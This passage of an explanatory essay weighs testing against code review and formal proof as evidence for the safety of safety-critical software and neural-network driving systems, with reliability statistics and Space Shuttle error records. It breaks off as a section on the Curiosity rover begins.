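# Can testing replace code analysis in safety-critical software and in machine-learned systems?

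## The claim that testing is enough, and what testing and code analysis are

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people, or destroy the vehicle or plant it controls. It controls airliners, shuts down reactors, sets the dose in radiotherapy machines and steers some cars. Before such software goes into service, somebody has to decide that it is safe enough, and most of the evidence for that decision comes from testing and code analysis. Testing, or quality assurance testing, means running the system on chosen inputs and checking what it does. Code analysis means examining the program itself rather than its behaviour. People can read the program text (code review), a tool can search the text for faults without running the program (static analysis), or somebody can prove mathematically that the program meets a stated property for every input in a stated range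 (formal proof).

Machine-learned systems fit this scheme badly. Their decisions come from numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A neural network, the most common kind, may have billions of these numbers, called weights, and a reviewer can check little by reading them. Engineers can still test such a system in the ordinary way, which raises the question of whether testing alone is enough.

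### An argument in two halves

Some people argue that testing has already replaced code analysis, because almost nobody vets safety-critical software line by line. NASA has done so for spacecraft, at great expense, but nearly everyone else accepts a program because it passes its tests, and software accepted this way has a mostly good record. They conclude that if tests are enough for programs that people could read but don't, it would be odd to hold a neural network to a stricter standard merely because reading it is useless.

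Programmers make parts of this argument when they discuss reliability. In a LessWrong discussion of *They Write the Right Stuff*, an article about the Space Shuttle's software, one commenter used "NASA" as a verb for taking excessive care, and thought that trying random inputs was a far easier way to find bugs than combing through a large code base. Another commenter, responding to John Regehr's blog post *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, proposed that testing "removes all bugs that matter".

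The argument makes a factual claim about how people accept software today and a claim of principle about how they ought to accept learned systems. Neither claim proves or refutes the other. People might rely on tests today and be reckless to do so. If they instead rely on a good deal of code reading and proof, testing might still be the right standard for a system that nobody can read.

The claim of fact is also harder to assess than it looks, because passing tests may be the last check before release without being the reason the software deserves trust. *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), by the computer scientist Tony Hoare, is the paper from which Regehr took his title. It surveys engineering practice and credits software's reliability to design inspection and review as well as to targeted tests and the removal of errors from products already in use. The NASA researchers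 Graydon and Holloway describe another basis for trust in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*. People often argue, usually without spelling it out, that software is fit for critical use because it conforms to a standard. Graydon and Holloway add that little is known about whether the standards work.

An engineer quoted in Vice's *How is critical life or death software tested* says that the logic controlling an industrial machine can be "very seat-of-your-pants". He is describing machines with a separate safety system, in which two processors of different design run code from two isolated teams and must agree. The safety system protects the operator, so the loosely written control logic is poor evidence of how engineers treat safety-critical software.

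### Templeton's two cars

Brad Templeton, an entrepreneur and consultant on self-driving cars, made the claim of principle most sharply. In October 2016 the startup comma.ai, which was building a driving system almost entirely from a neural network, cancelled its first product after a letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator. In *Comma.ai cancels comma-one add-on box after threats from NHTSA*, Templeton (2016) asked his readers to choose between two systems. One is conventional code that its makers fully understand, with one safety incident per 100,000 miles. The other is a black box, whose makers can see its inputs and outputs but have little idea how it decides, with one incident per 150,000 miles. Over 30 million miles, the understood system would have 300 incidents and the black box 200.

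In 2016 he wrote only that the choice was "not a no-brainer". By June 2017 he had taken a firmer position. In *Can we test robocars the way we tested regular cars?*, he argued that a law requiring the system people understand would be insane, since more people would get hurt and the only gain would be knowing why.

He had reasons besides the arithmetic. Neural networks were outperforming other methods at many of the problems engineers gave them. Conventional driving software is also so complex that its performance is hard to judge, so he suggested in *comma.ai's neural network car and the hot new technology in robocars* (2016) that the same test might work for any system, however it makes its decisions. The system would have to drive a million kilometres with fewer than two incidents, and the test would include every difficult situation that engineers had recorded or simulated. He also feared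 that regulations would rule out neural networks before anyone knew how useful they were. NHTSA's draft guidance of 2016 asked developers to document their reasoning in detail, and he objected in *NHTSA Regulations part 4* (2016) that no developer of a learned system could do this.

Templeton acknowledged that the black box is hard to work with. He wrote that engineers can examine any single state of a network without understanding it, and can correct an error without knowing how they did it or whether the fix will hold in other cases. In practice, they add training data until the error goes away, then replay old recordings to see whether anything else broke. With conventional code, a team that finds the bug and sees in the logs that it caused the error can be sure much sooner that the bug is gone.

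This doubt seems to weaken his example more than he allowed. A retrained network is a new system, and the record of one incident per 150,000 miles comes from the network before retraining. A patched program is also a new system, and a patch can affect other parts of the program, but its engineers can at least see which lines they changed. The example also assumes that both rates are known, although establishing a rate for rare accidents can take hundreds of millions of miles. In *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles to test a robocar* (2017), Templeton answered that society licenses teenagers after a very basic test and withdraws the licence if they prove dangerous, and that it could treat cars the same way.

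Templeton's readers raised other objections. In 2017 one of them, Talin, argued that a system people can explain has merits beyond its accident record, because engineers can correct a particular flaw quickly and the bereaved find a loss easier to bear when they know its cause. Talin thought a society might reasonably accept slightly more accidents for that. Templeton agreed that people want explanations for many reasons, but said that knowingly choosing the more dangerous system in order to feel better was not defensible. In a thread under *Critique of NHTSA's newly released regulations* (2016), another reader, Steve, imagined a driverless truck crossing the centre line into a bus. He thought the public would not tolerate a company that said it had "re-educated" its AI, and he wanted the vehicle to record how it had classified everything around it just before the crash. Templeton replied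 that a network running straight from camera to steering might have no such classifications to record. The economist Tyler Cowen had raised the same difficulty that July in Marginal Revolution's *Will we understand why driverless cars do what they do?* (2016), asking what would happen when people demanded a fix so that an accident could never recur. He also wondered whether opacity might help such cars on to the road by making them harder to object to.

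The most direct defence of testing came from David Rostcheck, who commented on the March 2016 post. He proposed training the network to expert level, freezing it, and road-testing it until it performs better than a professional driver. He argued that regulators already treat people this way, without inspecting their brains. The analogy is weaker than it sounds because, as another commenter, George McKee, observed, a teenager arrives at the driving test with sixteen years of training in navigation, which the examiner can take for granted. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in embedded software safety, objected more harshly in *A driver test for self driving cars* (2016) that an acceptance test can reveal that software is unsafe if something goes wrong, but passing it doesn't show that the software is safe.

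Carmakers now face a version of Templeton's choice. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla replaced its modular code, which its AI chief called much easier to debug, with a single network that handles the whole driving task. Axios reported in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that Waymo tried the same tools and concluded that they fall short on safety.

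### The case for systems that people can inspect

Luke Muehlhauser described the opposing view in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. He presented it as a common view in the field, not a consensus. On this view, black-box testing gives some confidence, but people can do further checks on a system they can inspect. For example, formal proof can expose faults in rare cases that testing seldom reaches. Engineers in safety-related fields therefore distrust neural networks even when their measured accuracy is very high, because nobody can show that the networks will perform well on all possible inputs. Muehlhauser concluded that reliability should come before capability where lives are at stake, and he recommended investing in transparent methods and in ways to make opaque ones clearer.

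He attached serious caveats. A system of 200 logical rules may be easy to follow, but it is far from clear that one of 100,000 is, and a program that can be read in principle may be opaque in practice. Formal methods are slow and expensive, and a proof covers only the hazards that somebody thought to specify. Templeton's example shows a further difficulty. Putting reliability ahead of capability is sound advice when the two compete, but in driving they largely coincide, since a car that recognises more pedestrians hits fewer of them. The transparent system may therefore be the less reliable one.

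A committee of the US National Research Council took a more demanding position in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). It said developers should begin by stating explicitly which property the system will have, to what level, and under what assumptions about its surroundings. For a railway signal, a wrong "stop" might be tolerable once in 10,000 hours because it only causes delay, but a wrong "go" only once in 100 million hours. By this standard, "one incident per 150,000 miles" falls short of an explicit claim, because it doesn't specify what counts as an incident or which roads the figure covers.

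The committee then asked for direct evidence that the finished product meets the claim. It held that following a prescribed process was not enough, and that testing usually was not enough either. An engineer who loads a steel beam at a few points can infer how it behaves in between, because physical quantities vary smoothly. Software can behave correctly on one input and disastrously on a nearly identical one, so tests provide little evidence about cases that nobody ran. The committee wanted analysis to cover those cases. In its view, a process that relied on testing and code review alone could not justify claims of extraordinarily high dependability. But it also held that nobody should depend on untested software, even software with a mathematical proof of correctness.

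### Five lines of code

A small program shows why the committee wanted both. Suppose that a car has to brake when it would otherwise hit the vehicle ahead within three seconds:

```
def must_brake(gap, own_speed, lead_speed):  # metres, metres per second
    closing_speed = own_speed - lead_speed
    if closing_speed < 0:                    # the car ahead is pulling away
        return False
    return gap / closing_speed < 3           # under three seconds to impact
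```

A tester tries three cases. With a gap of 20 metres and speeds of 30 and 20 metres per second, impact is two seconds away and the program returns yes. It returns no when the gap is 100 metres, and also when the car ahead is faster. All three answers are right, and the tests run every line of the program, so their structural coverage is complete by the simplest measure.

The program still contains a fault. If both cars travel at the same speed, the closing speed is zero, the third line does not catch it, and the last line divides by zero and halts the program. The comparison should have been "less than or equal to". Random testing might well miss this. If the speeds run from 0 to 40 in steps of 0.01, a thousand random pairs have a 78 per cent chance of containing no match. A reviewer who sees a division and asks what happens at zero finds the fault in a minute. A static analysis tool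 can find it by tracking which values the closing speed can take, though such tools also raise false alarms and miss real faults.

Suppose the comparison is corrected, but this car's radar reports the gap in feet. The five lines would still look right, and a reviewer would pass them unless they had the radar's manual. A formal proof would also succeed, because the program gives the right answer for every gap in metres. But one test-track run towards a foam dummy would expose the mistake, since a car closing at 10 metres per second would start to brake about nine metres from the target, with less than one second left instead of three.

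Mismatches like this between software and the world have killed people. The National Research Council's committee cited an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy winds in 1993. Its software allowed reverse thrust only when both main landing gears were compressed, which was meant to show that the aircraft was on the ground. The software met its specification, but the aircraft aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust came on, then overran the runway and hit an embankment, killing a pilot.

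Engineers distinguish a fault, which is a defect in the program, from a failure, which is the wrong behaviour that results when some input triggers the fault. The mistaken comparison is a fault as soon as the programmer types it, and it causes a failure when one car follows another at the same speed. Matching speeds are far more common on a motorway than in random pairs of speeds, so tests meant to predict failures have to follow the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use.

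### A program's text and a network's weights

If a team trained a small network to do the same job, the program text would describe only a general procedure: multiply the inputs by weights, add up the results, pass them through a simple function, and repeat. The text would not contain the three-second rule, and much the same text could serve a network that looks for tumours. Whatever the network had learned about braking would be in its weights, and Muehlhauser quotes several engineers who say that inspecting the weights explains very little about why a network gives a particular result.

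The word "fault" is also hard to apply here. A car may fail to brake even if its code has no defects and its training ran exactly as intended. Scientific American describes an early case, a van that the roboticist Dean Pomerleau had taught to steer with a neural network. The network went wrong at a bridge, although no line of code was wrong. Only by testing its responses to many different images did Pomerleau find that it had been using the grass at the roadside to judge the direction of the road, and the bridge had no grass. Interpretability research aims to make such discoveries by examining a network's weights and internal activity.

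### Two meanings of "replace"

Whether testing can replace code analysis depends on what the analysis was for. The National Research Council's committee distinguished between testing to find faults so that engineers can remove them and testing to justify trust in the finished system. Code analysis has the same two roles, and a method can be good at one and poor at the other. Hoare, whom the committee quotes, thought tests were chiefly valuable for exposing weaknesses in the methods and skills of the people who wrote the code, rather than for catching bugs or providing assurance.

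In the braking program, reading the code is better than random testing at finding the division by zero. But reading its five lines cannot show how many failures the fault would cause per thousand hours, because that depends on how often traffic settles at matched speeds, which someone has to measure.

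## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

Reading a program cannot show how often it will fail, so testers have to run it and count the failures. For safety-critical software the final count is usually zero, because developers fix the faults they find before release. The evidence is then an unbroken series of passed tests, and the longer the series, the stronger the evidence.

### The failure-free test rule

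Suppose a program fails on a randomly chosen input with probability p. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 100, the program still passes 100 tests in a row 37 per cent of the time, so 100 passes are weak evidence that its failure rate is any lower. It would pass 300 in a row only 5 per cent of the time. An engineer who sees 300 passes can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the program fails on fewer than one input in 100. Here, 95 per cent confidence means that a program with a higher failure rate than claimed would pass all 300 tests at most one time in twenty.

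To find n for any other claim, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C, where C is the confidence wanted, and take logarithms:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the rule requires about 3/p tests for 95 per cent confidence and about 4.6/p for 99 per cent.

For an emergency system that acts only on demand, the rule requires about 46,000 tests without a failure to support a claim, at 99 per cent confidence, of fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands (10⁻⁴). If each simulated emergency lasts a minute, one machine can run them all in 32 days. For a flight-control program that runs continuously, the rule counts hours instead of tests. A claim of fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, at 95 per cent confidence, requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

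Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defended a target of 10⁻⁹, which may look extravagant. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met the target would still have about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and an airliner has many such systems.

### Programs that run all the time

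NASA researchers Butler and Finelli gave the classic account of the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They began with the fact that a control program reads its sensors and computes an output many times a second. If p is the probability of failure per input and K is the number of inputs per hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). This is very close to 1 − e^(−Ktp), or to Ktp when Ktp is small.

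Their example was a system with at most a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. At ten inputs a second, the flight contains 360,000 inputs, so the program may fail on no more than about three inputs in a million billion (2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵). At that limit, testers running one copy would wait an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would wait 10⁶ hours, or 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

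Testing is much more promising for a program that seldom has to act, because the test has to cover the inputs the program will receive, and a program with one input a month receives very few. Butler and Finelli kept the same safety requirement, assumed that each test takes a tenth of a second, and calculated the expected test time for different rates of use.

| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
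|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a second | 114,000 years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

They thought the lower rows were optimistic, because slower systems usually do more work per input and somebody has to judge whether each answer is right. Developers also can't choose their row, because the application sets the input rate. A flight-control system, for example, needs ten inputs a second. Still, the table explains much of the disagreement about testing. Reactor protection software, which may go a year between demands, is near the bottom, and software that drives a car is near the top.

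### Fixing faults and extrapolating

Testers usually fix bugs as they find them, so the program's failure rate falls during testing. Statisticians have built "reliability growth models" that fit a curve to this improvement and extend it, hoping to predict a very low failure rate without waiting to observe it.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program, A1, failed on 98 per cent of inputs after testers had removed one bug and on 0.08 per cent after they had removed six. On a logarithmic scale the failure rates lay near a straight line, with each repair cutting the rate to about a quarter. If the line continued, testers would reach the flight requirement after removing 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would appear only once in about 107 trillion inputs, and at ten inputs a second, finding it would take 340,000 years. For the experiment's five other programs, the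 wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that a line fitted to a few early bugs holds for many more, which nobody could check.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a real command-and-control system. By the 40th failure, its testers had used 6,380 units of running time, and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th, they had used 74,364 units, and the average had risen to 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, so testers remove those first. The remaining faults are rarer, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

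Another way to reduce the testing might be to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion, and a modest test of each version would be enough. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can show that the versions fail independently. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Voting does improve reliability, but to know by how much, engineers have to measure how often versions fail together, which takes as much testing as measuring the failure rate of one extremely reliable program.

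### Faster computers and the judge of right answers

Much software is small enough to test very quickly. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes tests of a control algorithm already in service, run at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. A simple set-up ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. At that rate, a 32-core machine would need under eight minutes to run the 4.6 million tests required to claim one failure in a million at 99 per cent confidence. The algorithm alone could handle about a million cases a second per core, but most of the time went on the test oracle, a separate program that works out the right answer for comparison.

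In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument in light of such progress. They agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but thought the doubt now lay in the test set-up and the oracle. A simulator may feed the program unrealistic inputs, and an oracle may contain the same error as the program about what the right answer is. An engineer who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the oracle misses the failures that matter cannot get much past 99 per cent confidence from even a billion passed tests.

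They also clarified that their earlier paper had set no fixed limit on how low a failure probability anyone could support with evidence. Other writers had often credited them with a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. What engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence they can collect about it, and safety-related systems range from reactor protection with a few lines of code to air traffic control.

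### What code analysis adds to the sum

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini worked out how likely a program is to keep running without failure, for an observer who knows only how long it has run without failure since its last repair. After t₀ failure-free hours, the chance of another t is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program with 1,000 failure-free hours therefore has an even chance of another 1,000 and one chance in ten of another 9,000. The observer would need to have already seen a billion failure-free hours to give the program an even chance of a billion more.

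An engineer who has examined the code already knows something about how likely it is to fail. In Bayesian statistics, the engineer expresses this knowledge as a prior probability, a degree of belief held before the tests, and uses the test results to revise it. But few people can justify a complete set of beliefs about every possible failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) addresses this problem with conservative Bayesian inference. The engineer states only the one or two beliefs that the evidence supports and calculates the result under the least favourable assumptions about everything else.

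In their first example, an expert is 99 per cent sure that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000. In the worst case, the remaining 1 per cent is the chance that the system always fails, so the expert can rely only on a failure probability of about one in 95. Passing 50 tests without failure rules out that case and improves the figure to about one in 1,750. But the figure can never get better than one in 2,000, however many tests the system passes, because the expert has given no reason to believe anything stronger.

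A belief that the program may have no faults removes this barrier. Bishop and colleagues thought that experts would find this belief easier to defend than a claim that a faulty program fails extremely rarely. An expert can support it with the kind of evidence that code analysis supplies, such as the simplicity of the program's task and design, and proofs that important parts are correct.

Suppose analysis justifies a 90 per cent probability that a shutdown program has no faults, and the program then passes 1,000 realistic tests. How likely is it to pass the next 1,000?

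A program without faults is certain to pass every test, and a faulty one fails each test with some unknown probability q. If q is large, the first 1,000 tests would probably have exposed the fault, and if q is tiny, the program will probably pass the next 1,000 anyway. The worst case is in between, at about one failure in 1,400 tests, where a faulty program has a 48.7 per cent chance of passing any 1,000. With a 90 per cent prior probability that the program has no faults, the chance of passing the first 1,000 tests is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.487, or 0.949, and the chance of passing all 2,000 is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.487², or 0.924. Dividing 0.924 by 0.949 gives a 97 per cent chance of passing the second 1,000 after passing the first, compared with the ignorant observer's 50 per cent. With a prior probability of 50 per cent, the same calculation gives 83 per cent.

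*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives the formula used in this calculation and shows how fragile the result is. A single failure proves that the program has a fault, and the cautious engineer has offered no evidence about how often a faulty version might fail. The guaranteed chance of future success then falls to zero, however many tests the program has passed. To avoid this, the engineer needs separate evidence that the program would be very reliable even with a fault.

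*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) suggests that this reasoning explains how regulators can approve an airliner's software. Flight tests might provide 1,000 flights, while all the aircraft of one type may make 100 million or more over their lifetime. The tests cannot support a claim about the whole lifetime, but together with a strong prior they can support one about the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Six months of passenger flights without failure then support a claim about the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

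The weak point is the prior. A developer might justify it by the record of its methods, using a formula that Littlewood and Strigini gave in 1993. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and there is no other reason to trust it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Justifying 90 per cent would take eight successes out of eight, and 99 per cent would take 98 out of 98. In 2011 they complained that nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Code analysis can therefore make a very large difference to the calculation, but how large depends mostly on judgement.

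Developers of a large neural network can seldom justify much confidence that it is faultless. A network that recognises pedestrians, for example, will sometimes be wrong, so its developers have to rely far more on the number of tests.

### What the tests have to be like

All these calculations assume that the tests match the operational profile, the mix of inputs in real use. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insisted on an exact match. They imagined software that enters a hidden maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The supplier's records don't contain that combination, because nobody counts maintenance as normal use. A new customer's inputs otherwise match the records but occasionally include the combination, and each time the software stops doing its job.

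Testers may also be wrong about what a program's inputs are. Ladkin and Littlewood described a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals in any way. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

The tests must also be independent of one another. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warned that in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlations between failures can lead an assessor to make dangerously optimistic claims.

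Someone also has to notice every failure, which is hard when the right answer is uncertain. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a driverless car that decides whether to allow a planned manoeuvre or intervene. If the monitor brakes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to simulate the alternative to judge whether the decision was right. Records may also count the monitor's errors without distinguishing needless braking from missed danger. Salako and Muhammad found that such records could support dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors tried to use them cautiously.

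### When the program changes

Finally, the calculations assume that the program in service is the one that passed the tests. A repair meant to remove one fault can introduce another that causes failures much more often. Littlewood and Strigini thought the only way to become confident that this had not happened was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) concluded that testing must start again after any change, unless someone can justify keeping the earlier results.

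When conventional code changes, an engineer can analyze what the altered lines can affect and argue that everything else will behave as before. Retraining a neural network like Templeton's black box may change all of its weights, leaving little basis for such an argument.

Discarding all the old evidence would be wasteful, so statisticians have looked for ways to keep some of it. In 1997, Littlewood and Wright proposed a cautious approach, which keeps the failure in the record and assumes that the repair made no difference. Salako and Muhammad report that, under this rule, a claim that requires 4,602 demands with no failures requires 9,229 with one failure and 13,855 with two. Those totals assume that every failure probability was equally likely before testing, and some of the conservative priors that Salako and Muhammad tried require roughly ten times as many demands.

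Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much old evidence is worth when a driverless car moves from winter to summer conditions with the same software. They assumed that weather and traffic data made an assessor 90 per cent confident that summer driving was no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without failure were worth about 120 summer ones. They left software updates to future work. The 90 per cent confidence would be harder to justify for an update, because there is no equivalent of weather and traffic data to support it.

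### Whether probabilities suit design faults

Some engineers reject the use of failure rates for software. Daniels and Tudor argue that failure rates make sense for parts that corrode or wear out, but that software does neither and is either correct or incorrect. Standards differ on this point. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing, while DO-178C, the standard for airliner software, does not assign failure rates to software.

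Daniels and Tudor also give examples in which a long record of success is worthless. A program whose counter overflows on the 65,536th run will pass 65,535 tests and then fail. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and fail the next day.

Bishop and colleagues had already answered the objection in principle. They accepted that a program which fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever exactly those circumstances recur, but it is uncertain which circumstances cause failure and when they will arise. For example, the braking program that divides by zero always behaves the same way at matched speeds, but nobody can predict when two cars will match speeds.

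Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, responded to the examples by arguing that testing a date-dependent program without sampling the dates on which it will run is a textbook mistake and no reason to give up statistics. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, likewise argued that the examples violate the method's conditions. Littlewood and Strigini added that the simple model suits reactor protection well, because a demand is unlikely to affect another a year later.

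Probability does apply, but the leap-year example is still relevant. A tester will sample 29 February only if they suspect a calendar error, whereas someone reading the date-handling code has a fair chance of noticing the mistake without having suspected it.

Daniels and Tudor's own case relies on nearly 30 years of good service by airliner software developed under DO-178B and its successor. Littlewood and Strigini replied that this is also a statistical argument, but without the numbers. Making it properly would require showing that most of those systems achieved a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ and that following the standard was the reason.

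## NASA flight code: the Space Shuttle and the Curiosity rover

The Space Shuttle's flight software is the usual example of a program that people checked line by line. Its team read and tested the code very thoroughly and recorded the errors they missed, so their records are unusually good evidence of what each method can do.

The Shuttle's flight program controlled it from launch to landing. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) gives the program's size as about 420,000 lines, with another 1.4 million lines of software for building and testing it. During launch and re-entry, four computers ran identical copies and compared results every few milliseconds, so that they could drop a computer that broke down. A fault in the program would have made all four fail together, so a fifth computer carried a backup program that another company, Rockwell, had written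 independently. The crew could switch to it by pressing a button.

### Inspection before the build, testing after it

NASA and its contractor IBM agreed on detailed written requirements for the Shuttle's software before anyone wrote code, and kept them up to date through more than 2,000 changes before the first flight in 1981. Before the code was assembled into a working version, called a build, developers and testers inspected it together, led by a moderator.

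A separate group then tested the software. Tony Macina, an IBM manager, told Spector and Gifford in *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System* that this group was almost as large as the development group, reported to different senior managers, and was supposed to assume that nobody had tested the software. After IBM delivered a version, NASA usually spent another six to nine months testing it with the flight hardware and training crews on it.

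Like Butler and Finelli, the National Research Council held that tests alone could not show that such software was reliable enough. IBM relied instead on improving its methods. When someone found a fault, the team removed it, traced its cause, changed the step that should have caught it sooner, and searched the rest of the program for similar faults.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Shuttle Challenger, admired this attitude. As he described it, the final tests checked whether the earlier work had already made the program safe, and an error found that late was a serious matter. Hoare viewed the purpose of tests in much the same way.

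Testing time was also scarce. In *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, Orr (2015) recalls checking a calibration routine before the first flight. One run needed 18 hours on the test computer, which Orr had for three hours each weekend, so it took six or seven weeks.

### The errors that got through

Nancy Leveson, a software-safety researcher who has written about the Shuttle program, thinks its software was better than most software today, but she rejects the legend that this process made it perfect. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) describes how, about 20 minutes before the planned launch of the first flight, astronauts and technicians tried to start the backup program alongside the primary one and could not, because of a very small bug. The Shuttle flew two days later.

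Orr counted 2,764 errors that engineers found before that flight in versions IBM had already released to laboratories and training simulators. Nobody recorded how serious each one was. Among later errors in the launch and re-entry software, about one in 50 could have killed the crew, which suggests that about 55 of the 2,764 could have done so too. When Challenger was lost, for reasons unrelated to software, the program still contained more than 300 errors that engineers found over the next 25 years.

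Feynman reported that the final tests had found unexpected errors only about six times. This is hard to reconcile with Orr's figures unless the two men were counting different things. Feynman seems to have meant unexpected errors at the last formal stage of testing, while Orr counted errors of every size, wherever they were found, and could include those that nobody had yet found in 1986.

Orr also kept a much shorter list of errors that could have destroyed the vehicle. IBM released 17 of them from 1981 onwards. The team fixed seven before flight, one was on board only for a launch that was halted on the pad, and three were in dormant parts of the program. The other six flew in working code, some on nearly every mission up to Challenger's last, but the circumstances that would have triggered them never arose. The table lists these six and the one from the halted launch.

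| Found | What could have happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| September 1981 | All four main computers freeze if a third engine fails about a second after the second | Crew training in a simulator |
| July 1984 | Badly timed commands prevent the boosters or fuel tank from separating properly | First discovery unclear; a hardware test confirmed the danger |
| March 1986 | Control jets fire with no propellant if an engine fails during a 1.5-second window | Orr gives both a test and a code review |
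| April 1986 | An invalid entry by the crew overwrites vital data | Developers, while preparing a change |
| July 1986 | Launch and landing routines run at the same time after an early loss of engines | A test |
| October 1986 | Computers stop while taking over from one that has failed | A simulator run with a deliberate hardware fault |
| April 1988 | The Shuttle follows a dangerous path if an engine fails within 40 milliseconds of lift-off | A code audit by another contractor |

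Neither method is clearly ahead in the table, and both had missed several of these errors. The clearest example is the error from April 1986. If an astronaut typed an invalid number, the program correctly displayed an error message but then processed the number anyway. A programmer had left out the pair of statements that should have enclosed a block of code two and a half pages long, and the reviewers had overlooked the omission. The first round of tests exercised every decision in the module both ways, so they achieved full decision coverage. But the testers recorded only what happened inside the module, and the damage was outside it. Later testers missed the error too, because they checked that the right message appeared and not whether the program went on to process the number.

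In September 1981, the crew for the Shuttle's second flight were practising an emergency landing in Spain when all four main computers locked up. A routine for rearranging the fuel supply had restarted before finishing its first run and jumped to an arbitrary place in the program. The team then audited the code for other routines that could go wrong if interrupted halfway. The audit missed the error of March 1986, which was of exactly this kind. Orr believes that somebody examined the crucial variable during the audit and explained it away. The written requirements were so confusing that the dangerous sequence of events looked impossible. Testers had missed the error too, because they had never tried that timing.

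Another error shows the risk of relying on inspection alone. In 1982 IBM made what Orr calls an "ultra simple" change, replacing a fixed limit of 0.05 g with one that could vary by mission. The new value was supplied as 1.61 feet per second squared, which equals 0.05 g, but the program read it as 1.61 g. In one kind of emergency, the Shuttle would have kept dumping fuel through its control jets after it should have stopped. IBM had inspected the change but released it without testing, and a crew in a simulator discovered the mistake before it flew. As with the radar that reported feet instead of metres, the code could look right to anyone who did not know which units the number would arrive in.

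Running the program revealed ten of the 17 dangerous errors, and analysing it without running it revealed the other seven. Many of these errors had already passed an inspection, so the list leaves out whatever the inspections caught. The counts therefore don't show that running the program was the better method overall.

NASA's last risk assessments put the chance of a catastrophic software error during launch at one in 4,400 per flight, compared with one in 90 for losing the Shuttle and its crew from any cause. The Shuttle flew 135 times without such a software error. By the failure-free test rule, this supports a claim of fewer than one failure in 45 flights, at 95 per cent confidence, and only if 30 years of changing software is treated as a single program. A claim of one in 4,400 would need about 13,000 failure-free flights, so most of NASA's confidence had to come from what its engineers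 knew about the code and its past errors.

Despite the Shuttle's reputation, its estimated risk would be high for an airliner. At that risk, a fleet making 100,000 flights a day would lose about 23 aircraft every day. The work was also expensive, with about 275 people supporting the software, or roughly one for every 1,500 lines of flight code.

### Curiosity: tools that read and people who decide

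The Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars in August 2012, depended on more code than all previous Mars missions combined. Its landing software would run once, for a few minutes, in conditions that engineers could not accurately reproduce on Earth.

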